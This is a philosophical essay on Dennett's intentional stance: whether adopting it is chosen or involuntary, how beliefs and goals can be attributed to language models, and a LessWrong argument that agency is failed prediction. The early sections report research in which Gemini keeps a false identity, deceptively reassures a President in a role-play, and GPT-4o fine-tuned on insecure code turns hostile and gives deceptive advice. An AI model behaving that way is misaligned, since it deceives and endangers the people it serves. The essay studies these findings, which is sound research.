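In one experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked, as did prompts like those people use to get around a model's safeguards. When Gemini was told to *pretend* to be Qwen, the claim didn't persist in the same way, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just following instructions stubbornly. Smith and colleagues thought the original instructions had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

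A prompt from MASK, a set of prompts for testing honesty, cast Gemini as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether the documents are secure, and the agent knows about an incident it would rather hide. Gemini assured him that everything was fine, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. After scenarios from this set, telling the model it could stop role-playing and asking it about itself almost always brought back its usual identity.

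Within the scene, we can predict that the agent will reassure the President whether we attribute the beliefs to Gemini or to a character it is playing. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody says the game is over, so an observer can test them by saying so. The test isn't decisive, because Smith and colleagues pointed out that a model's readiness to leave a role when asked may not show that it disbelieved the scenario beforehand. Asking a model whether a scenario is realistic has a similar problem, because the question may prompt the doubt.

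Attributing goals is also difficult. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, and so infer what they believe from what they do. Nobody has a comparable list of goals for language models. An observer who is unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals will struggle to infer either from its behaviour, just as someone who sees a woman walk east can't tell whether she is going to a café without knowing whether she has heard that it moved.

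We can also compare what people say with what they do. In an ordinary conversation, a language model only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues suggested studying models that do things, such as writing and running code. In Smolin and Wilder's study, too, the models' "decisions" were choices from a written list, and no patient got a test because of them. The prompts also gave the models little reason to play a character or mislead anyone. A belief that predicts answers under those conditions might predict much less in a conversation that invites role-play.

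### Which thing has the belief

When we attribute a belief to a person, we know who is supposed to have it. This is less clear with a language model, which can take part in many conversations at once and behave differently in each. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that even someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to decide which outputs come from the same believer.

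In 2025, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman started from a view close to Dennett's, that having beliefs is a matter of being predictable from them. On this view, we should look for something whose behaviour we can predict from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing things up more finely than necessary. The model as it runs in one conversation is a better candidate than the model as a whole, which may write as a doctor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another. Goldstein and Lederman expect the model in a single conversation to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt gives it.

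Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the believer to the conversation. One computer may process the first message and a computer in another state the second, while both handle other people's conversations, so the believer can't be a piece of hardware. He uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs, much as Dennett allowed for belief-analogues in 1971. A service may also switch models partway through a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers thinks we are still talking to the same thing afterwards, because the new model takes over the conversation so far.

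Beckmann and Butlin disagree about this last case because of how the models work. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a second line of verse to follow one ending in "grab it", they found internal activity representing the word "rabbit" before Claude had written any of the new line. This activity influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. An observer who knew about the plan could predict the first model's ending but not the second's.

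They also propose that the believer might be a persona, a stable character with values and traits, rather than the conversation as a whole. In one experiment, a long conversation about the model's own experience gradually led it to claim, without being told to, that it was conscious. Someone who expected only a helpful assistant pursuing the user's goals wouldn't have predicted this, but someone who recognised the new persona could predict what it would say next. One difficulty is that the new persona has access to everything the old one was keeping track of, and we don't usually say that a person whose character changes has become somebody else.

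The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates and thinks the lasting character we seem to talk to is an illusion. According to Keeling and Street (2026), he argues that several models may help produce one character in a single conversation, so the character is not a continuous mind.

To measure part of this dispute, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases per domain five times, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer could usually predict a model's decision to some extent from answers that followed a different piece of reasoning than the decision did, but answers that followed the same one generally worked better.

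We can attribute beliefs to different things depending on what we want to predict. What a model learned in training will affect all its conversations, so it makes sense to attribute that knowledge to the model. If a user tells it that a meeting is on Thursday, only that conversation will reflect the fact. A change of persona may change how the model uses either piece of information.

### Predicting in unfamiliar circumstances

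Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the intentional stance can't by itself support predictions about circumstances very different from those we have observed. He had in mind the argument that an AI system might cause human extinction because it was pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the stance has predicted the system's behaviour well so far, we still need a reason to think it will also predict behaviour that leads to human extinction, which no one has observed. Shah thought that reason would have to come from somewhere else, such as how the system works inside, trends in how AI systems behave, or the kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

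In the same discussion, someone replied that we can ask for more than a good record, and look for an account of the system's beliefs and goals that also predicts what it will do in new kinds of situation. Such an account should match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which would require assumptions about how the system is built. Those assumptions would explain why the account should carry over to new situations, but they wouldn't replace it, because we would still be asking what the system wants and what it will do to get it.

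Shah's main point, that past success isn't enough, is accepted in the reply. Past success isn't enough for animals either. We expect them to act sensibly in new situations because we know that they evolved and can learn. Smolin and Wilder's tests on unseen domains provide some evidence that a belief-based account can carry over, but every domain used yes-or-no questions in much the same format, which is very different from the circumstances Shah was worried about.

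In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. On half of the evaluation questions, it then expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence or gave deceptive advice. Models trained on secure code never did. Someone who predicted GPT-4o's behaviour from its record as a helpful assistant would have been wrong, and so would someone who assumed that the training had only given it a preference for insecure code.

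Other researchers later found a direction in the model's internal activity corresponding to a malicious or "toxic" persona. Increasing activity in that direction made a model behave badly, and reducing it suppressed the bad behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the training had shifted the model towards a character it could already play. This gives an observer reason to expect that training a model to do one kind of harm may lead it to do others. The observer can predict which ones by asking what such a character would want.

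## What it means for the stance to be chosen or involuntary

In *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free". In the same essay he said that people use the stance habitually and effortlessly, that engineers lapse into it, and that we cannot avoid taking it towards ourselves and other intelligent beings. These remarks, which seem to conflict, belong to different arguments.

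Dennett said that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work if they took it is an objective fact. He was answering the worry that the same thing might be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He had already explained this freedom in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (Dennett 1973, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), where he agreed with the neuroscientist Donald MacKay that the choice of stance is "up to us", something we decide rather than discover. Nothing we find out about a chess computer proves that we must or must not treat it as a rational agent, because the choice depends on what we are trying to do. Someone could be free in this sense and still find the habit of taking the stance very hard to break.

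Dennett used the words "habitual and effortless" in a passage about whether people really use the method. He asked why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college create and award degrees whenever it liked. The full answer is long, but most of us can easily produce it by thinking about what people would then have reason to do. We do this so readily that we hardly notice we are reasoning about beliefs and desires.

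Dennett described an opponent who objects that if engineers can't think clearly about a space probe without talking about what it wants, this is just another human weakness and no reason to call the probe a believer. Dennett granted only that engineers may need to talk this way to think clearly about the probe. Even if they do, they could refuse the stance and accept understanding the probe less well.

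The remark about unavoidability comes at the end of the story about the Martian who predicts people from physics. Dennett immediately added that whether the stance is unavoidable depends on our interests. We can think of a colleague as a physical object, but if we also want to learn what she knows, we have to treat her as someone who knows things. He allowed less choice in how we see ourselves, since anyone who makes predictions, even from physics, has to see themselves as having beliefs. He later made a similar claim about scientists in the abstract of his 1988 summary of his views, where he called the strategy "virtually unavoidable" in artificial intelligence and cognitive science. PsychTable's *Intentional Stance* entry reproduces the abstract.

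The remarks are therefore consistent. The facts never make the stance necessary, although some of our purposes do, and we usually take it without effort. This doesn't settle whether people who take the stance have decided to. Dennett's instructions begin with deciding to treat the thing as a rational agent, but someone with a lifelong habit of taking the stance may never make that decision.

### Swearing at a printer

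It is hard to say whether people choose the intentional stance, partly because "adopting the stance" can mean several things. Suppose Maya is printing papers ten minutes before a meeting. The printer stops after two pages and displays a message that the paper tray is empty, although she has just filled it. She swears at the printer.

It may look to her as if the printer is refusing to cooperate. If so, she has an impression of agency, meaning that she experiences the printer as acting for a reason. She may also believe that the printer has goals, such as making her late, though she would almost certainly deny this if a colleague asked.

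She might then use beliefs and goals to predict what the printer will do. It "thinks" the tray is empty and "wants" paper before it continues, so it will probably start again if she pushes the tray in until it clicks. Finally, she may hold the printer responsible, blaming it and feeling that it owed her better.

Only the prediction about the tray is the intentional stance as Dennett defined it, and that prediction doesn't involve spite. The goal that helps Maya get her papers is different from the one she complains about. We can't tell from her swearing which of the four is going on, because people also swear when they stub a toe.

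### The four marks of an automatic process

Psychologists usually ask whether a mental process is automatic, which is a more exact question than whether it is chosen. Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, distinguished four marks of an automatic process. It may start without the person intending it, take little attention, go unnoticed or be hard to stop.

In models from the 1970s, a process had either all of these marks or none. Wegner and Bargh explain why psychologists gave up this view. Typing and driving take little attention once practised, but people start doing them on purpose. In experiments by Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), participants searched for a target among other items on a rapidly changing display. After enough practice with the same targets, they found one among sixteen items as quickly as among four. The search had become very efficient, but they still searched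 only because they meant to.

People can also act out of habit instead of doing what they intended. William James described a man whose wife sends him upstairs to dress for dinner with guests. His mind is on his troubles at work, and when the guests arrive he is asleep in bed in his nightclothes. He went upstairs on purpose but got into bed out of habit, without deciding to.

The same problem affects research on how people judge one another. According to Wegner and Bargh, many studies found that people can infer someone's character while paying attention to something else, but the researchers had told the participants to form judgements of people. The studies therefore showed that these judgements take little effort, but not that people make them unintentionally.

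Moors (2015), in *Automaticity*, also separates control over starting a process from control over preventing or interrupting it. On her definition, a person controls a process only if they have a goal about it and that goal is met because they had it. Someone might be able to start a process at will but not stop it, or to stop one they never meant to start.

Maya's prediction about the tray may come without effort, and she may not notice that she has credited the printer with a belief. But she makes the prediction because she wants her papers, and she can drop it as soon as a technician tells her the sensor is broken. Dennett's words "habitual and effortless" describe this process well, but being habitual and effortless doesn't make it involuntary.

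### Impressions that outlast correction

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, and it still looks longer after you have measured both and believe they are equal. You can't make the difference disappear by trying, but you can decide not to rely on how the lines look. If you were cutting a shelf to match one of them, you would use the measurement.

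An impression of agency may work the same way. The printer may look spiteful to Maya even though she knows it isn't. She didn't choose to have this impression, and perhaps she can stop it only by looking away. But she can refuse to act on it by calling a technician instead of pleading with the printer.

Research on stereotypes offers a parallel. Wegner and Bargh describe work by Patricia Devine in which people couldn't prevent a stereotype about a group from coming to mind when something reminded them of that group. People who were motivated to avoid using the stereotype when judging an individual could do so.

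The distinction also makes people's behaviour towards social robots less puzzling. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, ask why people treat these robots as mere designed artefacts yet willingly interact with them as if they were real agents. They think Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance can help explain this. Someone can greet a robot without changing their mind about what it is, just as someone can look at the two lines without forgetting that they measured them.

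However, some visual impressions are easier to change than the Müller-Lyer illusion. For example, many people can switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in a well-known drawing when they want to. If the impression of agency is more like this, people have some direct control over it. The only way to find out is to ask people to stop seeing agency and check whether they succeed.

### Believing and accepting

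Maya can't make herself believe that the printer is spiteful just by deciding to, and if she did believe it, she couldn't stop that way either. David Hume's account suggests that people just happen to lack this ability, according to *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that the inability follows from what belief is.

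Williams started from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. If Maya could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. The lecture notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) identify two arguments here. The first is that, before acquiring the belief, she would have to think of it as a view about what the printer is really like, while intending to adopt it whatever the printer is really like. The second is that, afterwards, she would have to consider the belief true while knowing that she had acquired it without regard to its truth. Williams contrasted this with blushing. We can't blush at will, but he thought we might have been able to.

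Williams's argument faces several objections. It may not rule out the more modest view that we can choose what to believe only when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition, also imagined people who can will themselves to believe things but never remember having done so while they still hold the belief. The argument about what happens afterwards doesn't apply to them, though Bennett still thought Williams's conclusion was right. Whether or not believing at will is possible in principle, these objections give us no reason to think that Maya can do it, and the evidence on whether printers act out of spite is not evenly balanced.

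We can influence our beliefs indirectly. Someone who wants to believe that the light is on can switch it on. Maya could read the service manual, and any suspicion she had of the printer would probably fade. We choose the action, but the change in belief that follows is involuntary, like blushing after deliberately doing something embarrassing.

Beliefs can also form before we assess them. Wegner and Bargh contrast Descartes, who thought that we first understand an idea and then decide whether it is true, with Spinoza, who thought that we accept an idea in the act of understanding it and may reject it afterwards. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested these views by showing people statements about the words of a supposed new language and labelling each one true or false. On some trials, another task interrupted participants while they were assessing the statement. The interruption made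 them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not more likely to remember true ones as false. If Spinoza was right, someone in a hurry who thinks "it's doing this on purpose" may briefly believe it.

Accepting something as a working assumption is different from believing it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, whereas to accept it is to adopt a policy of reasoning from it. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and build her whole case on that assumption while suspecting that he isn't. She can start when she takes the case and stop when the trial ends, without any new evidence.

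A person can set aside the assumptions behind Dennett's stances without concluding that they are false. In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett imagined being asked whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. He works it out on paper and says yes. The other person replies that it should, but that its designer was no mathematician, and hands him the blueprints. Dennett can no longer assume that the calculator is well designed, because that is what the other person wants to know. He sets the assumption aside, "not as false but as question-begging". If the other person has just dropped the calculator on the floor, Dennett also stops assuming that it works as its designer intended. In neither case has he concluded that the machine is badly designed or broken, and it may still give the right answer.

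The decision Dennett called free is therefore best understood as a decision to accept the assumption of rationality, not to believe it. A predictor can start, withhold or stop using that assumption, though their predictions may be worse as a result. Having only one way to predict something isn't the same as being unable to refrain from using it, although some people argue that a person in that position is forced to see the thing as an agent.

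Acceptance can still lead to belief. On Dennett's view, if attributing beliefs to a machine yields enough reliable predictions, then the machine really has beliefs. Someone who began with this as a working assumption might become convinced of it, but by the successful predictions rather than by their decision to adopt the assumption.

### Resenting and managing

Treating something as answerable involves feelings, and people have less control over these than over what they assume. The philosopher Peter Strawson described these feelings in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will feel a kind of resentment in the second case that you won't in the first. Strawson thought resentment and gratitude are responses to the goodwill or ill will other people show us.

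Some excuses make resentment inappropriate without changing how we see the person. We learn from "He was pushed" or "He didn't realise" that he meant no harm, and we go on expecting goodwill from him. Other excuses, such as "He's only a child", suggest that we should stop expecting it in the usual way. We may then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. We can still fight him, talk to him and even negotiate with him, but we can't quarrel with him and can only pretend to reason with him.

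Strawson thought we can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, perhaps to escape the strain of a relationship or out of curiosity. A manager might stop being offended by a rude colleague and start working out what sets him off. But Strawson thought that, being human, we can't usually keep this up for long. He found it practically inconceivable that people would ever give up resentment and gratitude altogether, even if they became convinced that earlier causes determine everything anyone does.

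With printers, the default is the opposite. We normally treat them as things to manage, and resentment only briefly interrupts this. Maya probably can't decide whether to feel resentment, but she can decide whether to kick the printer. If she learns that a worn roller caused the fault, she may calm down or become angry at whoever was supposed to replace it, but she is unlikely to forgive the printer.

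Dennett thought that Strawson and MacKay had conflated taking the intentional stance towards something with treating it as a person who has claims on us. He called the
second the personal stance, and considered it a further step. In his view, taking the intentional stance involves no moral commitment. A hunter may stalk a tiger by asking what he would do if someone were hunting him, and then shoot it without being inconsistent. Nobody does anything monstrous by dismantling a chess computer or even, Dennett added, a robot with which they have had long conversations. He allowed that the personal stance might often be "psychologically irresistible" once someone has taken the intentional stance, but insisted that it is "logically distinct".

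Strong feelings don't require the intentional stance either. Dennett mentioned a gardener's concern for flowers, a miser's for coins, and some people's affection for their cars. Maya could be furious with the printer without predicting anything from its goals, just as a chess player can predict an opponent's moves without feeling anything. Dennett's later *Conditions of Personhood* discusses the idea that whether something counts as a person depends partly on the stance we take towards it, and that it must be able to reciprocate, which a printer can't do.

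Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, argues that being able to predict someone's behaviour from their beliefs and desires isn't enough to justify holding them responsible for it. He imagines Josephine smashing a priceless vase. If she did it during an epileptic seizure, we don't blame her. If she did it so that nobody else could own what she couldn't have, we do, because the act came from her. Puttergill thinks that when we hold people responsible we take a different stance, which he calls the folk stance. Dennett could accept that predictability isn't enough, since he regarded the intentional stance only as a precondition of any moral stance. They disagree about whether we can still hold someone responsible if a mechanism fully explains what they did.

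Dennett didn't always distinguish the intentional stance from the personal stance. In a 2023 magazine essay about AI systems that pass for people, quoted in Crooked Timber (2023), he wrote that people naturally tend to see a person in anything that seems to converse sensibly. He called this adopting the intentional stance, which he said is "easy to invoke and almost impossible to resist, even for experts". In 1973 he would have called it the personal stance. The earlier distinction is more useful here, because someone can predict a chatbot's answers from what it seems to believe without feeling that they owe it anything. If he was right that we can hardly resist treating such systems as people, it doesn't follow that we can hardly resist predicting them from their goals.

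### What would count as evidence

Different findings would show that each of the four is involuntary or chosen.

| What the person does | Evidence that it is involuntary | Evidence that it is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Has an impression of agency | It comes unprompted and stays when the person tries to see only a mechanism | The person can switch it on and off on request |
| Believes that the thing has goals | The belief survives the person's wish to be rid of it | None is likely, though people can choose which evidence to look at |
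| Predicts from goals | The person goes on doing so while trying to use another method | The person changes method on request, or when another works better |
| Treats the thing as answerable | Resentment remains after the person learns that the thing meant no harm and tries to let it go | The person can set resentment aside when there is a reason to |

Moors's definition of control explains why so many of these tests involve trying. If Maya never tries to stop seeing the printer as spiteful, we can't tell whether she could. A quick judgement is also weak evidence that the stance is involuntary, because the person may have intended to make it. If a researcher asks people whether a machine has intentions, the question may prompt them to look for some.

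The wording of an answer can mislead as well. Someone who says that a printer "has a mind of its own" could be reporting an impression or a belief, or complaining that they can't tell what it will do next. Asking what they now expect the printer to do, or whether they think it deserves blame, would help to distinguish these.

Suppose people talk about a machine's goals more when they urgently need to predict what it will do. They may have chosen to think about its goals because doing so is useful, or the need may have made them think that way without any decision. To tell which, a researcher could give them another way of predicting the machine that works just as well, ask them to use it, and see whether they still predict from its goals.

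## The argument that failed prediction forces people to see agency

People often say that a computer has a mind of its own when they have no idea why it is doing something. A writer using the name shminux drew on this complaint in *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, posted in June 2015 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Shminux guessed that agency, the capacity to act and make choices, is often just the observer's inability to explain and predict what the agent does.

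A commenter asked whether this was the intentional stance. The reply was that the two are similar, but that failing to predict behaviour forces us into something like the stance, as we explain the behaviour, often subconsciously, by agency, free will and choices. According to the reply, this makes it "not so much a 'stance', but an involuntary action".

The post gives several examples. When a program misbehaves, its user often feels that a hostile intelligence is opposing them, and may swear at the computer or even hit it. The programmer who wrote the code sees bugs, and fixes or documents them. A nurse told shminux that nurses similarly learn to treat difficult patients as algorithms that need debugging, to avoid getting upset with them. Someone who has trouble escaping a tornado because they keep failing to predict its path may feel that it is chasing them on purpose.

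### Hume on unknown causes

The idea appears in Hume's essay *The Natural History of Religion*, published in his *Four Dissertations* (1757), which discusses why people came to believe in gods. Hume thought that unseen causes bring people health or sickness, and plenty or want, without warning. He thought these causes were tiny parts of people's bodies and of other objects, working together as regularly as a machine. Most people can't take nature apart to discover this, but hope and fear keep them thinking about the causes, and they need something definite to imagine.

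According to Hume, we fill gaps in our knowledge of causes through a universal tendency to think of everything as being like ourselves. We see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds. Unless experience and reflection correct us, we also "ascribe malice or good-will to every thing, that hurts or pleases us". We therefore imagine that the unknown causes have thoughts and passions, and sometimes human bodies.

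In Hume's account, the failed prediction must also concern something that matters to the person. He thought fear turned people towards gods far more often than happiness did, since we accept good fortune as our due and seldom ask who sent it. He thought gamblers and sailors were especially superstitious because their lives depend heavily on accident. Regular events don't prompt people to ask who caused them. A healthy newborn animal seems ordinary, but a deformed one alarms people and sets them praying.

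Hume thought people could resist the tendency. He denied that belief in gods is an instinct like resentment or love for one's children, because travellers had reported nations with no religion and no two nations agreed about the gods. Circumstances could therefore prevent the belief. He also noticed that poets give feelings to trees and rivers without anyone taking them literally, although some people do come to believe in river gods. Even philosophers had said that nature has a horror of a vacuum. So Hume thought that the tendency starts involuntarily, but that reflection can stop it from becoming a belief. His evidence was poor, since he relied on ancient authors, travellers' tales and sweeping remarks about "barbarous" nations.

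### When no other prediction works

The reply about involuntary action amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. When people can't make any useful prediction of what something will do, they come to explain its behaviour by agency.
2. They don't decide to do this, and they can't help it.
3. If people can't help taking a stance, they haven't chosen it.
4. So people don't choose to take the intentional stance towards things they can't otherwise predict.

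The third premise is hard to deny. A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* challenged the first, pointing out that nobody can predict a coin flip or a die roll, yet hardly anyone except a few gamblers sees agency in them.

The post had anticipated this by separating randomness from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which a person can't put odds on what will happen. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can't predict the next flip, but can usefully predict that about half of a thousand flips will be heads, and can tell a good bet from a bad one. A person who has no model of something can't do either.

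Another commenter said that the weather doesn't seem like an agent either, at least to people today. The reply was that forecasters can run many simulations and get odds good enough for planning a picnic, but nobody can do the same for the conversation at the picnic, beyond guessing likely topics such as the weather and the food. This defends the premise for people who have seen a forecast. But people who get caught in a shower without having seen one don't usually think the rain meant to soak them.

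One commenter thought that people see agency when they feel they don't understand something. We can't predict coin flips but we understand them, and long experience makes us think we understand the weather. This would explain the walker. It also changes the premise, because people can feel they understand something they can't predict, or predict something they don't understand. A computer user swearing at a frozen screen can neither predict nor understand it, so we can't tell from the post's main example which of the two matters.

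The computer is also an odd example of something we can't usefully predict, since it almost always does what its user expects. Another suggestion in the comments fits it better. Perhaps something feels like an agent when our predictions of it are much better than chance but never perfect, especially if they are occasionally very wrong. On this view, a coin is too random to seem like an agent and a pendulum is too regular.

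Surprising behaviour can also suggest agency when it is clever. One commenter asked the text editor Emacs to replace "blue" with "red", and was delighted when it also replaced "Blue" with "Red" and "BLUE" with "RED". They got the same feeling of agency from this as from a bug. They hadn't predicted it, but they could see at once why it was sensible. The failed prediction alone can't account for the feeling, because most other things Emacs might have done would have surprised them just as much.

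### The tornado that follows you

The tornado seems the best case for the first premise, because a person running from one is frightened and has no idea where it will go. But a commenter objected that a tornado won't follow anyone by chance. If it kept following you as you tried to get away, that would be evidence of purpose.

A small calculation supports this. Suppose a tornado can move in any of four directions. If it moves at random, it goes each way with a probability of 0.25. If it is chasing you, suppose it goes the way you have just run with a probability of 0.8, and each of the other three ways with a probability of about 0.067. If it goes your way three times in a row, the evidence favours a chase over random movement by (0.8 / 0.25)³, or about 33 to 1. If it goes some other way all three times, the evidence favours random movement by about 53 to 1.

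You might have failed to predict the tornado's movements in both cases. Your failures support the idea that it is chasing you only if its movements fit what a pursuer would do. In the first case you also have a new way to predict the tornado, by assuming that it will come towards you. You are then predicting its movements from a goal, and this seems to be working.

In reply, shminux imagined that your own movements disturb the air and so draw the tornado after you. You would then think the tornado was an agent, although the only agency would be yours. The commenter called this remarkably improbable and gave real examples of one thing following another: a bumper sticker follows a car, iron filings follow a magnet, objects near a planet follow the planet, and a dog follows its master. The commenter saw purpose only in the dog, because it uses energy to stay with its master, whereas nothing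 has to use energy to stay near the Earth's surface.

The imaginary disturbance is a fair example of how something can follow you without wanting to. But it shows how good evidence can mislead someone, which is different from having no predictions and being forced to see an agent.

### What the nurse stops doing

The second premise is that people can't help explaining things by agency when prediction fails. The post's examples suggest that people can sometimes avoid doing so. Nurses learn to stop treating difficult patients as people who deserve their anger, and parents of young children get similar advice. Their need for the advice suggests that their first reaction was not deliberate, but the advice would be useless if they could never change that reaction.

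The nurse may also still be taking the intentional stance. A nurse who expects a patient to refuse a pill because the patient thinks it is poison is predicting behaviour from beliefs. The nurse has given up only resentment, which Dennett assigned to the personal stance. The angry computer user, by contrast, may resent the computer without predicting what it will do. Thinking "It hates me" doesn't help the user work out which key to press or what will appear on the screen next.

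A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* suggested that getting angry makes sense if you assume its target will respond as people often do, by changing their behaviour. A beeping smoke alarm won't respond this way, and the commenter couldn't explain why people shout at one anyway. The commenter also wondered whether hitting something that won't stop making a noise involves treating it as a person at all.

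Any involuntary reaction people have to failed prediction is therefore more likely to be an impression of agency, or anger, than the intentional stance itself. None of the examples in the post shows people predicting a thing's behaviour from its goals and being unable to stop.

### Whether agency fades with understanding

The post also makes a second argument, about what agency is. Some characters in a video game seem stupid and others seem smart, but the more you play and the better you can predict them, the less they seem like agents. The post extends this to people by way of Omega, an imaginary being from a puzzle in decision theory that can predict what anyone will choose. To Omega, humans would be automatons. Set out in steps, the argument is:

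1. The better an observer can explain and predict something, the less it seems like an agent to that observer.
2. For anything that seems like an agent to us, there could be an observer who can explain and predict it completely.
3. So anything that seems like an agent to us could seem like a mere mechanism to another observer.
4. There is no difference between being an agent and seeming like one to some observer.
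5. So whether something is an agent depends on the observer's ignorance.

Alan Turing had made a similar point about intelligence in a 1948 report. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his remark that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. So one person may think a machine intelligent while another, who has found out the rules it follows, does not. Turing added that we are not tempted to see intelligence where there seems to be little underlying plan. On his account, then, people would not see intelligence in coin flips, which are unpredictable but don't look planned.

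A story in the comments on the post supports the first premise. Someone practised the fighting game Brawl until they could beat all their friends by getting them into situations where the friends always reacted the same way. After throwing a friend off a ledge, for example, they only had to wait for the jump and attack. It felt like playing against the computer. But they still couldn't reliably beat the best player in their state, who told them that they too played like a robot.

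Another commenter thought that predictability was irrelevant here, and that the friends seemed robotic because they were predictably *wrong*. An expert who could follow a player's thinking and approved of the strategy would hardly call the player a robot. Someone complained in a longer comment that the post switches between agency, intelligence and being a person. A player whose moves are easy to predict may look stupid, but is still acting and making choices.

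The commenter who blamed predictable mistakes also gave a counterexample. They had written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food particles and predictably finds and eats them. They knew exactly how it worked and were still quite willing to say it had agency, though much less than a human.

Someone can understand how a chess program works without being able to predict its moves. In another LessWrong discussion, someone said they still take the intentional stance towards chess programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They understand the method but can't do the calculations. They may know some of a program's weaknesses, but mostly think of it as something that picks good moves, especially if it plays better than they do.

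The first premise implies that explaining and predicting always go together, but the chess player can explain how the program works and still can't predict its moves without thinking about its goal. Someone defending the premise could say that only prediction matters, and that the program would stop seeming like an agent to anyone who could calculate fast enough. This defence works less well for the robot, whose author can explain how it works and predict that it will get the food. The author probably can't predict every turn it makes, but nobody needs to know the turns to see that it is trying to get the food.

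How people see themselves is another difficulty for the argument. Someone who has just decided to make coffee can confidently predict that they will, and feels no less like an agent for it. A commenter's explanation was that we feel like agents because we think, usually correctly, that whichever plan we choose will happen because we chose it. The post suggests that people who know themselves well may come to see their own responses as automatic, but then adds "Or maybe not."

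### From seeming to being

Even if the first three steps were right, the conclusion would follow only with the fourth, because the argument needs being an agent to depend on the observer, as being surprising does. A film stops being surprising to you once you know the ending, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is still surprising apart from any viewer. A moth on a tree trunk also stops being hard to see once someone points it out, but it was a moth all along.

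One commenter disagreed, saying that people evolved to mistakenly see agency in dangerous or unpleasant things because it is safer to see an agent that isn't there than to miss one that is. Shminux objected to calling this a mistake because they saw no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. They wrote that to a superintelligence, we are computer processors without agency.

Someone replied that people don't stop behaving as agents just because an observer knows how they work. Shminux answered that the question is whether agency remains a good abstraction for someone who knows everything about a complex system, and preferred to say only that modelling people as agents can sometimes be useful. That claim is weaker than the fourth premise and much closer to Dennett's view. The dispute is then the same as the one about Nozick's Martians, and Dennett's answer, that an observer who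 doesn't need a pattern can still miss something real by ignoring it, applies here too.

A similar theory holds that free will exists only in relation to other creatures. Someone objected that Robinson Crusoe would then have lost his free will when he was marooned and got it back when he met Friday. The obvious reply is that Crusoe can observe himself, but then he would seem to lose his free will again whenever he became too absorbed in building his hut to think about himself, which is no easier to believe.

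### Failure and success in Dennett's account

In *True Believers*, Dennett also introduced the intentional stance as what we can turn to when other methods fail and even the design stance is "practically inaccessible". But he expected it to work only where there was also some reason to think the thing was well designed. Tornadoes don't meet that condition, because neither engineers nor natural selection have shaped them to catch people.

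Failed prediction can also drive people away from the intentional stance, as it did Dennett's asylum attendant. The nurse in the LessWrong post is in much the same position. The nurse presumably could not make sense of the difficult patient's behaviour, so by the first argument the patient should have seemed more like an agent. Instead, the nurse is trained to treat the patient more like an algorithm. Dennett's account can explain this, because when any way of predicting fails, we have a reason to try a different one.

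Whether the new method is any good is a separate question, which for Dennett only its success can settle. He remarked that astrologers' predictions sometimes come true by luck, or because they are so vague that almost anything would confirm them. "My computer hates me" is similarly vague. A crash confirms it, and if the computer works all morning, the user can say it is waiting for a worse moment. Maya's prediction about her printer's paper tray was different, because it would have been wrong if the printer hadn't started again.

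In 1971 Dennett held that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how an observer is trying to predict it, which sounds much like the conclusion of the second argument. He could say this because he had not yet claimed that intentional systems really are believers. Once he did, he denied that whether something is a believer depends on how clever the observer is.

A commenter on the LessWrong post came close to Dennett's later view while agreeing with shminux. They proposed that we assign a mind to something when its shortest complete description is longer than the shortest description of its goal. A chess program takes many pages to describe, but "it is trying to win" takes five words. This comparison doesn't depend on what a particular observer knows. It also explains why complexity isn't enough, since a storm takes even longer to describe but has no goal that would shorten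 the description.

### Surprise as a property of the thing

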